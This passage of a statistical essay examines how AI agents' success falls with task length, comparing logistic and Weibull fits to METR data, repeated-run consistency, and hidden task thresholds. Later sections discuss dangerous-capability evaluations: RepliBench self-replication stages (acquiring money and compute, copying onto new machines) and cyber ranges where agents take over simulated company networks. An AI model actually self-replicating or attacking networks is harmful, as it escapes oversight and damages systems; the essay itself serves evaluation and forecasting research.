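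The model does much worse for later agents. For Claude Opus 4.6, with its 12-hour horizon, it predicts an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, while METR's fit implies 70 minutes.

### Why Ord changed his mind

Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull and logistic curves to METR's data, a comparison Ord had asked for. The estimated Weibull shape parameter, κ, was below 1 for every agent and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. More capable agents had longer horizons, but κ showed no clear relationship to capability.

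In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that the hazard is probably not constant. He was convinced because κ was significantly below 1 for every agent. He points out that a better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because the Weibull curve includes exponential decay as a special case and so can never fit worse.

The change matters most for tasks much shorter or longer than the horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon and κ = 0.6 succeeds on 20% of eight-hour tasks, compared with 6% under the half-life model. But its 99% horizon is 6 seconds, compared with 104 seconds under the half-life model.

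The evidence against a constant hazard is good but somewhat weaker than it looks. Hamilton obtained his intervals by resampling individual results, and found that resampling tasks gave similar ones. Neither method accounts for similarities between tasks in the same family, so the intervals are probably too narrow. Errors in human times flatten a Weibull curve as well as a logistic one, so an agent with a measured κ of 0.9 could have a true κ of 1. Values near 0.6 are probably too low for timing errors to explain. Even if κ is below 1, the hazard need not fall during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same average curve.

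Exponential decay may fit other kinds of work better. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* reports moderate support for it on 50 mathematical puzzles. Its fits to binned results had a median R² of 0.92 across the 22 agents with the most data, where 1 would be a perfect fit. However, binning removes much of the scatter, and many smoothly falling curves would also have a high R².

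### Are human curves shallower?

Hamilton also fitted a Weibull curve to the results of the people METR had timed and found a κ of about 0.37. This implies a transition of 12 doublings, compared with 5 to 7 for the leading agents, so people's success declines more gradually as tasks get longer.

The result does not depend on the Weibull shape. Ord read from METR's plot that people succeed about half the time on 90-minute tasks. The post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* puts their success rate at 22% on 16-hour tasks, based on METR's logistic fit. A logistic curve through these two points has a β of about 0.53, which is as steep at the horizon as a Weibull curve with κ = 0.38. By the post's calculation, GPT-5 beats METR's baseliners on tasks of up to 4.5 hours and does worse on longer ones, although its 50% horizon is only 2.3 hours.

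The comparison has two weaknesses. The human curve pools people of different ability, while each agent has its own curve, and Ord notes that pooling makes a curve shallower. METR's payment scheme also encouraged people to abandon long tasks, which partly explains the low human success rates. Without that incentive, the human curve would probably be even shallower.

Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a human-like κ because its 50% horizon was long but its 80% horizon was only average. Hamilton's update of 3 February instead found an ordinary κ and a human-like value for the parameter that sets the overall failure rate. Ord says he is puzzled by this and suspects noise in the data. A single agent's κ seems about as unreliable as its β.

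### Failures on easy tasks

A logistic fit becomes shallower when an agent fails very easy tasks. Counting every task under 15 minutes as a pass for Claude Opus 4.6 cut its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and nearly doubled its 80% horizon.

In an example from Barry's note for METR, the curve predicts 99.9% success on a group of easy tasks, but the agent passes only 90% of them. The average log-likelihood penalty is 0.69 per run. A curve shallow enough to predict 90% on these tasks would reduce it to 0.33.

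Psychologists met the same problem when measuring perception. In a typical experiment, an observer has to detect a faint signal, and the researcher plots the success rate against the signal's strength. Observers occasionally blink or lose concentration, and so miss even very strong signals. Psychologists call these errors lapses. Wichmann and Hill (2001) studied how they affect the fitted slope, using the formula

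success rate = γ + (1 − γ − λ) · F(x)

where

- x is the strength of the signal
- F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1
- γ is the success rate from guessing alone
- λ is the lapse rate.

In their example, an observer does six blocks of 50 trials and makes only one mistake at the strongest signal, on the very last trial. This error reduces the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560 if λ is fixed at zero. If the fit can also adjust λ, the slope hardly changes, at 1.062.

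The example is extreme because the last block is far from the others. In the manuscript version of *The psychometric function I* (2000), Wichmann and Hill also simulated 672,000 experiments with more ordinary designs. With λ fixed at zero, the fit underestimated the slope by up to 30%. The bias was worst in designs that included very easy trials.

Larger experiments had about the same bias but narrower confidence intervals, so with 960 trials the true value was often outside the 95% interval. Wichmann and Hill recommend estimating λ from the data within a narrow range, which they set at 0 to 6%. Fixing λ at a small value in advance worked only if the true rate was within about one percentage point of that value.

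METR's suite resembles the most vulnerable designs, since 66 of its 228 tasks take people 30 seconds or less. Guessing rarely works for agents, so γ is about zero and the formula becomes Barry's logistic with a ceiling, in which λ is 0.5%. He based this figure loosely on human reliability research, which found errors in 0.5% to 1% of trivial tasks. Adding the ceiling lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 only from 12 hours to a little over 11. Wichmann and Hill's simulations suggest that this may be because 0.5% is too low. If Opus 4.6 fails 3% of easy tasks, allowing for 0.5% removes only a small part of the bias.

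The comparison with human lapses is imperfect. A lapse in a perception experiment happens at random, so the same observer would probably succeed on the next trial. When an agent fails an easy task, it often fails every run, which suggests that the task is hard for agents or that its recorded time is wrong. Including a lapse rate would still keep these failures from distorting the fitted slope of the average curve, but the rate would not measure carelessness.

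### How much the choice changes the results

Barry tried eleven alternatives to METR's standard fit. These included the shapes described above and versions that minimize squared error instead of maximizing likelihood. A failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success counts ten times as much as one where it predicts 50% under maximum likelihood, but four times as much under squared error.

For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods differ by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and about 2 in the 80% horizon. Compared with METR's standard fit, most alternatives give a shorter 50% horizon and a longer 80% horizon, and so a steeper curve. The largest changes Barry finds for recent agents are a 35% reduction in the 50% horizon and a doubling of the 80% horizon. If one method produced both changes for Opus 4.6, the implied β would rise from 0.59 to about 1.15. Other agents' horizons generally depend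 less on the method.

Part of the disagreement comes from errors in human times. The next table shows Barry's horizons for Opus 4.6 before and after his SIMEX correction for these errors. The uncorrected figures for the last three methods are approximate because they were calculated backward from his percentage changes.

| Method | 50% horizon, before | 50% horizon, after | 80% horizon, before | 80% horizon, after |
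|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12 h | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 10 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 36 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Logistic with ceiling | 11 h 10 min | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 17 min | 1 h 25 min |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 8 min | 1 h 14 min |

The longest 50% horizon is 44% above the shortest before the correction, and only 15% above it afterwards. The correction failed for local regression because some curves never fell to 50% once Barry had added noise. Methods without a formula have this weakness because nothing sets the shape of their curves where the suite runs out of tasks.

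### Which shape predicts best?

The logistic with a shared slope scored best in Barry's test on left-out task families. Local regression, the Weibull curve and most of the other logistic versions, including the one with a ceiling, came next with similar scores.

Hamilton's comparison is just as close. He used the Bayesian information criterion, which scores a curve on its fit and its number of parameters. The logistic and Weibull curves both have two parameters, so the one with the higher likelihood scores better. The Weibull scored better for seven agents and the logistic for seven. A combined analysis of all agents slightly favored the logistic.

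The flexible shared curves of Nguyen and Fithian predicted better than a straight logistic line, as described earlier. To see where the curves did better, Nguyen and Fithian scored the predictions separately at each success level. At 80%, for example, the score depends only on whether the fitted 80% horizon separates the tasks the agent passes at least that often from the others. The straight line was worse at nearly every level above 40%, but little of this improvement was in predictions for the strongest agents.

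Prediction tests provide little evidence about the curve's shape at very high success rates. In the first table's example, the logistic curve predicts a 1% failure rate on 73-second tasks, and the Weibull predicts 1.6%. If the logistic is right, using the Weibull lowers the log-likelihood on these tasks by only about 0.001 per run on average. Differences between the shapes on mid-length tasks, or a few unusual task families, can easily outweigh this.

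### What the data exclude

The results on METR's tasks most clearly rule out exponential decay, which allows only one ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons. Most agents' ratios are well below that value. The results also rule out a sudden drop from certain success to certain failure, even after allowing for errors in human times.

The Cauchy curve looks doubtful too. Nguyen and Fithian give GPT-4 a horizon of 4 minutes. A Cauchy curve with this horizon and the table's steepness would predict at most 94% success even on one-second tasks, but the original GPT-4 passed 98% of its SWAA runs. To reach 98% on five-second tasks, the curve would have to be about four times as steep. Barry does not include the Cauchy among the shapes that predicted about as well as the logistic.

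The logistic, the Weibull and the logistic with a ceiling all remain possible. Hamilton finds the Weibull more natural because the logistic predicts almost no failures on short tasks, whereas real systems always make some random errors. This is a better argument for a ceiling than for a Weibull curve, which also approaches 100% success as tasks get shorter. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before looking at the data, but acknowledges that the logistic fits slightly better.

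### Very high and very low success rates

The remaining shapes agree best between 20% and 80% success, where METR's results are most informative, and diverge quickly outside that range. Ord puts the Weibull's 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic's and calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain". Hamilton reports that the Weibull horizon becomes 10 and then 100 times shorter at extreme success rates, but he labels both figures 99.9%, so one label must be a misprint.

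The gap depends on the points at which the two curves are matched. If they agree at 50% and 80%, as in the first table, the 99% horizons differ by a factor of 1.8. If κ is 0.6 and the curves agree at 20% and 80%, the horizons differ by a factor of about 4 at 99% and 12 at 99.9%.

If the curve keeps its shape as horizons grow, these factors can be converted into time using METR's two doubling times, 89 and 196 days. A factor of 1.8 is less than one doubling and takes about two and a half to five and a half months. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings and takes between 13 months and 2.3 years. A forecast of when agents will be 99% reliable at some dangerous task could be wrong by that much because of the curve's shape alone.

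Many safety claims concern success rates this high. An agent needs 93% success on each task to have an even chance of completing ten in a row, and 98.6% to have an even chance of completing 50. Arguments that agents are still too unreliable for a long harmful operation, or that an agent is reliable enough to run a critical system, therefore depend on the part of the curve where the shapes differ.

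Estimates of rare successes also depend on the curve's shape. In the table's example, the predicted success rate falls to 1% at a task length of about 20 hours on the Weibull curve and 198 hours on the logistic. This difference matters if someone can try a harmful task a hundred times and needs only one success. METR's suite has too few tasks this long to determine which curve fits better.

At the high end, tasks are cheap, but the suite would need many of them. Reliably telling a 1% failure rate from a 1.6% one would take about 2,500 independent tasks, by a standard sample-size calculation. Hamilton estimates that failure rates around 0.01% would require more than 10,000 to 20,000. METR's 66 SWAA tasks, many of them closely related, fall far short. Hamilton adds that short tasks differ in kind from long ones, so even thousands of them might not show how often a much better agent would fail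 at hour-long tasks it can nearly always complete.

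## Can a gradual average curve hide sharp thresholds in single tasks?

The curves in the previous section describe success averaged over many tasks of the same length. This average can fall smoothly even if every task has a sharp threshold.

Suppose every task is a step, so that agents below some level of ability always fail it and agents above that level always pass. Suppose also that tasks of equal length differ in how hard they are for agents. A task that takes people t minutes is then as hard as a typical task of t · s^z minutes, where z follows a standard normal distribution across tasks and s is the factor that corresponds to one standard deviation of difficulty. An agent with a 50% horizon of h passes the task if t · s^z is below h. Among tasks of length t, it passes a share of

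p = Φ(ln(h/t) / ln s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ(x) is within one percentage point of the logistic function σ(1.7x), so the average curve looks logistic, with a slope of

β ≈ 1.7 / ln s

If s is 4.7, β is about 1.1. An agent with a two-hour horizon then passes 81% of half-hour tasks and 19% of eight-hour tasks, even though its success rate on any one task is either 0% or 100%. If s is 17, β is about 0.6. METR's fitted slopes mostly lie between these two values of β, so tasks with perfectly sharp thresholds could have produced them.

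If single tasks have sharp thresholds, the average curve describes uncertainty about where a task's threshold lies. With s = 4.7, the middle 80% of thresholds for one-hour tasks span 5.7 doublings of horizon, which take about 17 months at METR's faster doubling time and three years at the slower one. Over that period, agents would pass a growing share of one-hour tasks. But if one of those tasks were dangerous, agents would go straight from always failing it to always completing it.

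Real tasks could also lie anywhere between perfect steps and curves as gradual as the average. If each task has its own logistic curve with slope b, the average slope β approximately satisfies

1/β² = 1/b² + (ln s / 1.7)²

The table shows which combinations of s and b produce an average slope of 0.8.

| Difference in difficulty at equal length (s) | Slope of a single task (b) | Transition width of a single task in doublings |
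|---|---|---|
| None (s = 1) | 0.8 | 7.9 |
| 2-fold | 0.85 | 7.5 |
| 4.7-fold | 1.2 | 5.4 |
| 7-fold | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 8-fold | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| 8.4-fold | infinite | 0 |

All six cases give the same average curve, so the average slope sets only a lower limit on the steepness of a single task. Estimating the steepness more closely requires a quite precise measure of how much tasks of equal length differ, because raising s from 4.7 to 8 more than triples b.

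### Moss's estimate and the 80% dispute

Jonas Moss estimated this spread in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, using an item response model with a difficulty and a discrimination for each task. A task's difficulty is a linear function of its log human time plus a random deviation. One standard deviation was equivalent to a 4.7-fold change in task length, so a ten-minute task that is two standard deviations harder than usual for its length is about as hard as a typical task of nearly four hours. Subtracting errors in human times of the size Barry measured would leave a spread of about 4-fold.

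A spread of 4.7 is large enough for METR's tasks to be perfect steps only if the average slope is about 1.1. With an average slope of 0.8, the curves for single tasks would be steeper than the average curve, but success would still take more than five doublings of horizon to rise from 10% to 90%.

Moss used the spread to make a different point, about 80% horizons. He distinguished two definitions:

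- The typical 80% horizon is the length at which an agent has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for its length.
- The marginal 80% horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance on a task picked at random.

The typical and marginal horizons agree at 50%, but at 80% the unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than the unusually easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's 15 minutes. He argued that METR's figure is close to the typical horizon and so overstates the length of tasks agents can do at 80% reliability by about a factor of ten.

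Kwa and Barry replied under the post that METR's fit is already close to marginal. Kwa explained that the data near one hour include every run of every task of about that length, and that METR never calculates an average difficulty for a given length. Barry added that when a fit has no term for differences between tasks, those differences affect the shape of its curve. The hard tasks in the data make the fitted curve shallower. Moss conceded that he had been wrong to call METR's horizon typical, but he still doubted that METR's fit gives the marginal horizon, because it never averages explicitly over the differences between tasks. The post's summary still contains the original claim.

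Kwa expects correct marginal horizons to be longer than METR's, because noise in human times makes METR's curves too shallow. Consistent with this, Barry's Bayesian model gives marginal 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent agents. Unlike Moss's model, Barry's treats tasks with estimated human times separately.

The gap Moss reports between the typical and marginal 80% horizons is also too big for his reported spread in task difficulty to explain. If every task had a perfectly sharp threshold, the typical 80% horizon would equal the 50% horizon, and a 4.7-fold spread would make the marginal 80% horizon 3.7 times shorter. If success changed gradually on each task, the gap would be even smaller. But for the most recent agent in the original post, which Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, the typical 80% horizon is about 110 minutes and the marginal one about 5, a factor of 22. Moss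 attributes the whole gap to differences in difficulty, but his tasks also differ in discrimination. Low-discrimination tasks would add failures far below the horizon, which might explain the rest of the gap.

Opus 4.5's raw results on five-minute tasks could help settle the question. If its marginal 80% horizon is 5 minutes, it fails a fifth of these tasks. Under METR's curve, with a 50% horizon of just under five hours and a β of 0.8, it fails about 4%.

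### What repeated runs show

Repeated runs of the same task give more direct evidence of how much tasks differ. If an agent had a 50% chance of success on every task at its horizon, six independent runs of a task would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time. If the agent were instead certain to succeed on half the tasks and certain to fail on the other half, all six runs of a task would always have the same result.

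Nguyen and Fithian made this comparison across METR's whole suite. Assuming that the success rates from the shared-slope fit are correct and that runs are independent, they expected about 60% of run sets to be unanimous. This figure is high because most tasks are far from any given agent's horizon, where nearly every run passes or nearly every run fails. In the data, 83% of run sets are unanimous, so mixed results are less than half as common as they would be if human time alone determined an agent's chance of success.

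An evaluation of GPT-6 Astra in *cua-speedrun* (2026) shows an even stronger pattern. The agent attempted 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer use, five times each. It fully solved 42 tasks in every run, 2 tasks in four of the five runs and 6 in none, so 48 tasks had the same result every time. If each task had had the average success rate of 87%, only about 25 would have. The agent solved 87.2% of tasks in an average run and 88% at least once in five runs. If the runs had been independent and every task had had the same success rate, the second figure would have been almost 100%.

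Agents are not this consistent everywhere. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on video game logic, Qwen-3.8-Max solved 28% of tasks in all three attempts, 38% in none and 35% in only some. Two other agents had mixed results on 26% and 36% of tasks. A Princeton University page on agent reliability also concludes that agents often fail on repeat attempts at tasks they can solve. But even in *GameLogicBench*, success rates differ a lot between tasks. If every task had Qwen's average success rate of 45%, about 74% of tasks would have had mixed results instead of 35%.

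A task can give unanimous results without being a step. For example, a task with a 90% success rate will pass six runs in a row 53% of the time. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that the spread of measured success rates combines real differences between tasks with noise from having few runs. Nguyen and Fithian therefore compared the observed share of unanimous tasks with an expected share instead of just counting them.

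A rival explanation is that the runs influence each other or share a cause. An agent that produces nearly the same output every time will repeat its successes and mistakes, and runs launched together may all hit the same server fault. Zhao checked for problems shared by runs launched together by comparing pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches, where a batch ends when no run starts for an hour. Same-batch pairs agreed no more often. The excess correlation was −0.04 on TH1.1 (95% interval −0.18 to 0.09) and 0.01 on TH1.0 (−0.11 to 0.12). But the test is weak, since in simulations with a true excess correlation of 0.1, it detected the excess at most 13% of the time.

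Repeated runs can also agree because a task suits a particular agent unusually well or badly. Nguyen and Fithian's item response model includes a correlation between runs even after accounting for the agent's ability and the task's difficulty, because an agent may know a particular software library or have a blind spot. Two agents with equal horizons could therefore differ completely on the same task, with one passing every run and the other failing every run.

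### What two runs reveal that one cannot

Zhao worked out what repeated runs can add to a success curve. He started from the claim, which Ord and Hamilton based on fitted Weibull curves, that an agent's hazard of failure falls as a task goes on. In his model, an agent's chance of passing a particular task is

p = exp(−Z · (t/c)^k)

where

- c is a constant that sets the time scale for the agent
- Z is a difficulty factor that differs between tasks of the same length
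- k describes how failure builds up within a task: the hazard is constant if k = 1, rises if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1.

His argument has three steps.

1. **One run per task is not enough to find k.** Averaging over tasks with different values of Z flattens the curve. Zhao proves that a logistic average curve with slope β can come from any k of at least β, given the right distribution of Z, and from no smaller k. A curve with β = 0.8 fits a falling hazard (k = 0.8), a constant one (k = 1) and a rising one (k = 2) equally well, and a larger sample of tasks would not help.
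2. **Two runs add information.** The chance that two independent runs of a task both succeed is p², or exp(−2Z · (t/c)^k). Doubling the exponent has the same effect as making the task 2^(1/k) times longer. The curve for two successes therefore has the same shape as the curve for one, but lies 1/k doublings to the left.
3. **The distance between the two curves gives k.** For an agent with a two-hour horizon, the length at which two runs both succeed half the time is 50 minutes if k = 0.8, 60 minutes if k = 1 and 85 minutes if k = 2. If every task were a certain pass or a certain failure, the two curves would coincide.

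The same reasoning applies to longer series of runs. According to Zhao, Merlet Echavarría (2026) fitted curves for four successes in a row to METR's data and found horizons 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary ones on TH1.0 and 2.39 times shorter on TH1.1, which implies a 1/k of about 0.6. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard and runs were independent, an agent would need an 84% success rate per run to have an even chance of four in a row. With β = 0.8, its four-run horizon would then be eight times shorter than its ordinary one. The measured drop is much smaller, so an agent that has passed a task once is much more likely to pass it again than its average success rate suggests.

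Zhao finds no clear evidence of a falling hazard, since the 95% interval for 1/k never lies entirely above 1 in the analyses he counts as formal evidence. For the strongest agents, those with horizons of at least 100 minutes, the estimates mostly point to a rising hazard. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has a 1/k of 0.53 on TH1.1 (interval 0.29 to 0.93). The table shows how many of the strongest agents have an interval entirely below 1.

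| Runs and tasks used | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with baselined human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | not available | 0 of 6 |

The result for TH1.1 disappears when Zhao restricts the analysis to tasks with baselines. Smaller samples widen the intervals, but the estimates also change. Over all eligible agents, the median 1/k is 0.66 for the full suite, below the medians given earlier of 0.78 for baselined tasks and 0.98 for estimated tasks. Mixing the two kinds of task may therefore have produced part of the apparent rise in hazard.

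The conclusion also depends on several assumptions that METR's data can't confirm:

- Runs of a task are independent once its difficulty is fixed. A leftover correlation of between 0.26 and 0.65, depending on the agent, would be enough to raise a strong agent's 1/k to 1 on TH1.1.
- The spread of difficulty is the same at every task length. Nguyen and Fithian's model lets the spread change with length.
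- The average curve is logistic. Zhao also tried a more flexible curve, but the resulting intervals were too wide to be informative.
- Which tasks have repeated runs has nothing to do with how hard they are in a way that changes with length.
- A task that takes people t minutes behaves like the first t minutes of a longer task.

In Zhao's own check, the model does not describe every agent well. Under the model, the curve for three successes should be 1.58 times as far from the ordinary curve as the curve for two. But the estimates from two and three runs differ significantly for 5 of 20 agents on TH1.1 and 3 of 31 on TH1.0.

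Without the last assumption in the list, k measures how quickly failure becomes likely from shorter tasks to longer ones with the same Z, rather than anything about the course of a single task. METR never observes the same task at two lengths, so its data cannot show which reading is right. Zhao suggests giving agents sections of one task, each longer than the last, and running each section several times.

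### From failure within a task to improvement across agents

Whether a capability has a threshold depends on how success on the same task changes when a better agent attempts it, not on whether a single agent's hazard rises or falls within the task. An agent could make errors at a constant rate while its successors cross a sharp threshold because one of them acquires a skill the task requires. The hazard could also rise steeply within tasks while success across agents improves slowly.

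Zhao fits each agent separately, so deriving a threshold from his k requires a further assumption. Suppose a better agent has a larger time scale c but every task keeps its Z. Success on a single task would then rise from 10% to 90% over 4.4/k doublings of horizon. With a k of about 2, typical of the strongest agents on the full TH1.1 suite, this is 2.2 doublings, compared with 7.9 for an average curve with β = 0.8. With the median k for baselined tasks, it is about 3.5 doublings. But if Z partly reflects the match between an agent and a task, it changes with each new agent, and these widths are too narrow.

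A simple model from Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* shows how much depends on this. Hilton represents a task by a set of random numbers, one for the difficulty of each subtask, and an agent by another set. The agent succeeds if its largest number exceeds the task's largest. With n numbers for the agent and m for the task, the chance of success is n/(n + m), which is a logistic curve with β = 1. The average curve is the same whether the numbers are redrawn for every run or stay fixed, but single tasks behave very differently:

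| What stays fixed between runs | Runs of one task by one agent | Doublings of horizon for one task to go from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Hilton's version) | Independent | 6.3 |
| The task's numbers | Mixed, with a different success rate for each task | 4.4 |
| The task's and the agent's numbers | Always unanimous | 4.4 |

In the last case, every agent either always passes a task or always fails it. Yet among agents with the same horizon, some pass and others fail, and the share that pass rises over 4.4 doublings. A task may therefore have no threshold at a definite level of general ability, even when each agent's runs on it all agree. Testing a given agent on a dangerous task could show whether it can do that task, but its horizon could not reliably predict the result.

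METR's public tasks include some abrupt changes between successive agents. Barry's note for METR (2026) lists the six public tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 did not always pass. Opus 4.6 did much better on five of them. Four are the RE-Bench tasks described earlier, and the fifth is to find the formula behind a set of data, where success rose from 0% to 83%. Both agents scored 0% on the sixth task. The 50% horizon grew by only 1.3 doublings between the two agents. For success on one task to rise from 10% to 90% over 1.3 doublings, its slope would have to be about 4.8, several times steeper than any of METR's average curves.

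This looks like a threshold, but there are only six tasks, and the jumps could reflect Opus 4.6's particular skill at optimization more than the rise in general ability. A statistical model would need to give each task its own slope and allow for some agents being better suited to particular tasks to separate these two explanations. METR's standard fit does neither, and Barry lists task-specific slopes among the changes that were too extensive for his note.

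## How steep are the curves on self-replication, cyber and workplace tasks?

METR's slopes come from software and research tasks, but people worry most about other capabilities, such as an AI system copying itself onto new computers or taking over a company's network. Few of the suites that test these capabilities can measure a slope.

### Self-replication

RepliBench (2025) is a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. It breaks self-replication into simplified parts, such as passing identity checks for financial services or buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60%.

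AISI presents these results by date and type of task, not by human time, so they don't give a slope against task length, but they do allow a rough estimate of how success rises with ability. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, has one of about 2.3 hours. If AISI's best agents had similar horizons, the log-odds of success rose by at least 3.3 while the log of the horizon rose by 3.5. This implies a slope of about 0.95, or 1.4 if the success rate in early 2023 was really 1%. Average success on these evaluations therefore seems to have risen about as gradually as on METR's tasks, or somewhat more steeply.

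With only 11 evaluations, the estimate is very imprecise. AISI normally runs each task ten times per model. If a model's 110 runs were all independent, a 60% success rate would have a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 69%. If all runs of a task ended the same way, the data would amount to about 7 successes in 11, with an interval of 31% to 89%.

The average is also a poor guide to complete self-replication, which requires completing several stages in a row without detection. AISI found that the best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to them. If there were four equally hard, independent stages, each with a slope of 0.8, success at the whole chain would reach 10% about 4.4 doublings of horizon later than success at one stage, but would then take 6.1 doublings instead of 7.9 to reach 90%. Under these assumptions,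 the full capability would arrive later and somewhat more suddenly than the parts AISI measures.

### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for an agent to attack. One of AISI's two ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish this range, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model finished it in 6 of 10. The newer version also finished the second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

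The table gives exact binomial intervals for these counts. An exact interval excludes any success rate that has less than a 2.5% chance of producing a count at least as high as the observed one, or less than a 2.5% chance of producing one at least as low.

| Agent and range | Attempts finished | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
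| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Newer Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Newer Mythos Preview, Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same true success rate, counts at least as different as 3 and 6 would still occur about 37% of the time. The slope is even less certain. If the newer version has twice the 50% horizon of the older one, the rise from 30% to 60% implies a slope of 1.8 for this task, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.9 to 4.5. That interval includes no improvement, a rise as gradual as METR's average curves, and something close to a threshold.

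Counting completed steps makes progress look smoother than counting finished attacks. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished the attack, while the first version of Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and finished in three of its ten attempts. Its seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18 steps. If each step had been equally likely to end an attempt, that average would have been about 12. A few hard steps in the second half of the attack may therefore have stopped most of the unfinished attempts, but ten attempts are too few to establish this.

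An attacker may need only one success, so some evaluations count a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. With β = 0.8 and independent attempts, this scoring moves the 50% point to tasks 4.7 doublings longer and narrows the transition from 7.9 doublings to 5.8. If all attempts at a task end the same way, the curve does not change. A slope based on ten attempts is therefore not comparable with one based on single attempts.

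### Cyber tasks with difficulty levels

AISI also uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent must exploit a weakness in a system to find a hidden piece of text. It sorts them into four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert challenges, which AISI says no model could solve before April 2025. The levels reflect the skill and experience a person would need, so a fall in success from one level to the next can't be converted into a fall per doubling of task length. AISI gave recent models up to 50 million tokens (units of text) per attempt on the upper two levels but 2.5 million on the lower two, so a curve fitted across all four levels would be too shallow.

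AISI's "narrow" cyber suite is the best candidate for estimating a slope, because every task has a human time. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It publishes 80% horizons, such as 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not the slopes or the matching 50% horizons needed to calculate β. The one indirect clue is AISI's November 2025 estimate that both the 50% and the 80% horizon were doubling every eight months. Equal growth in the two horizons would mean that β stayed constant.

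The suite can't provide slopes for the newest agents. It has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 always solved five of them. AISI acknowledges that the tasks are too short to show how sharply reliability would fall on longer ones. Even six successes on six unrelated tasks are compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%.

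AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, partly because success rates without the limit are too high to calculate horizons. Without the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth long task on every attempt. The limit probably affects long tasks more than short ones, so it may account for some of the measured steepness.

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) applies METR's method to a hacking contest. Its estimate of the 50% horizon depends on what share of the top human teams counts as experts. The slope would also change with that share, unless the slower teams took longer by the same factor on every challenge.

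### Workplace tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026), the largest study outside software, found a far shallower curve than METR's. It contrasts two ways AI might take over work. A steep curve suggests a crashing wave, in which AI goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a narrow range of task lengths, then does the same on longer tasks. A shallow curve suggests a rising tide, in which success improves gradually at all lengths.

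They started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and proceeded as follows:

1. GPT-4 picked out the tasks on which AI could save at least 10% of a worker's time.
2. GPT-5 wrote concrete examples of each task, about 150 words long and containing all the necessary information.
3. Five of 41 AI models answered each example in at most 700 words.
4. A person with at least six months' experience in the occupation estimated how long the example would take a human and rated the answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

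The data cover 6,648 tasks, 12,078 examples and 60,845 ratings. The median example takes a person 2.75 hours. The models succeeded 60% of the time. Their log-odds of success fell by 0.27 for each tenfold increase in task duration, which is about 6.6 percentage points at the average success rate.

Dividing 0.27 by 2.303 gives a β of 0.12. Success would fall from 90% to 10% over 54 doublings of task length. If success were 90% on one-second tasks, it would reach 10% on tasks about 600 million years long, so the transition width has no practical meaning here.

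The curve was shallow in every comparison Mertens and colleagues made. The slope per tenfold increase was 0.27 for frontier models from 2023 and 2024 and 0.28 for those from 2025. It was 0.32 for large models and 0.23 for small ones. The slope fell to 0.21 when they counted only answers better than an average worker's, and to 0.17 when they controlled for occupation.

A flat curve also makes horizon growth misleading. In this study, the length of task that models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, faster than in METR's data. But the log-odds of success at a given task length rise by only 0.41 a year, so raising the success rate from 10% to 90% would take almost 11 years. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates.

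### How large is the gap with METR?

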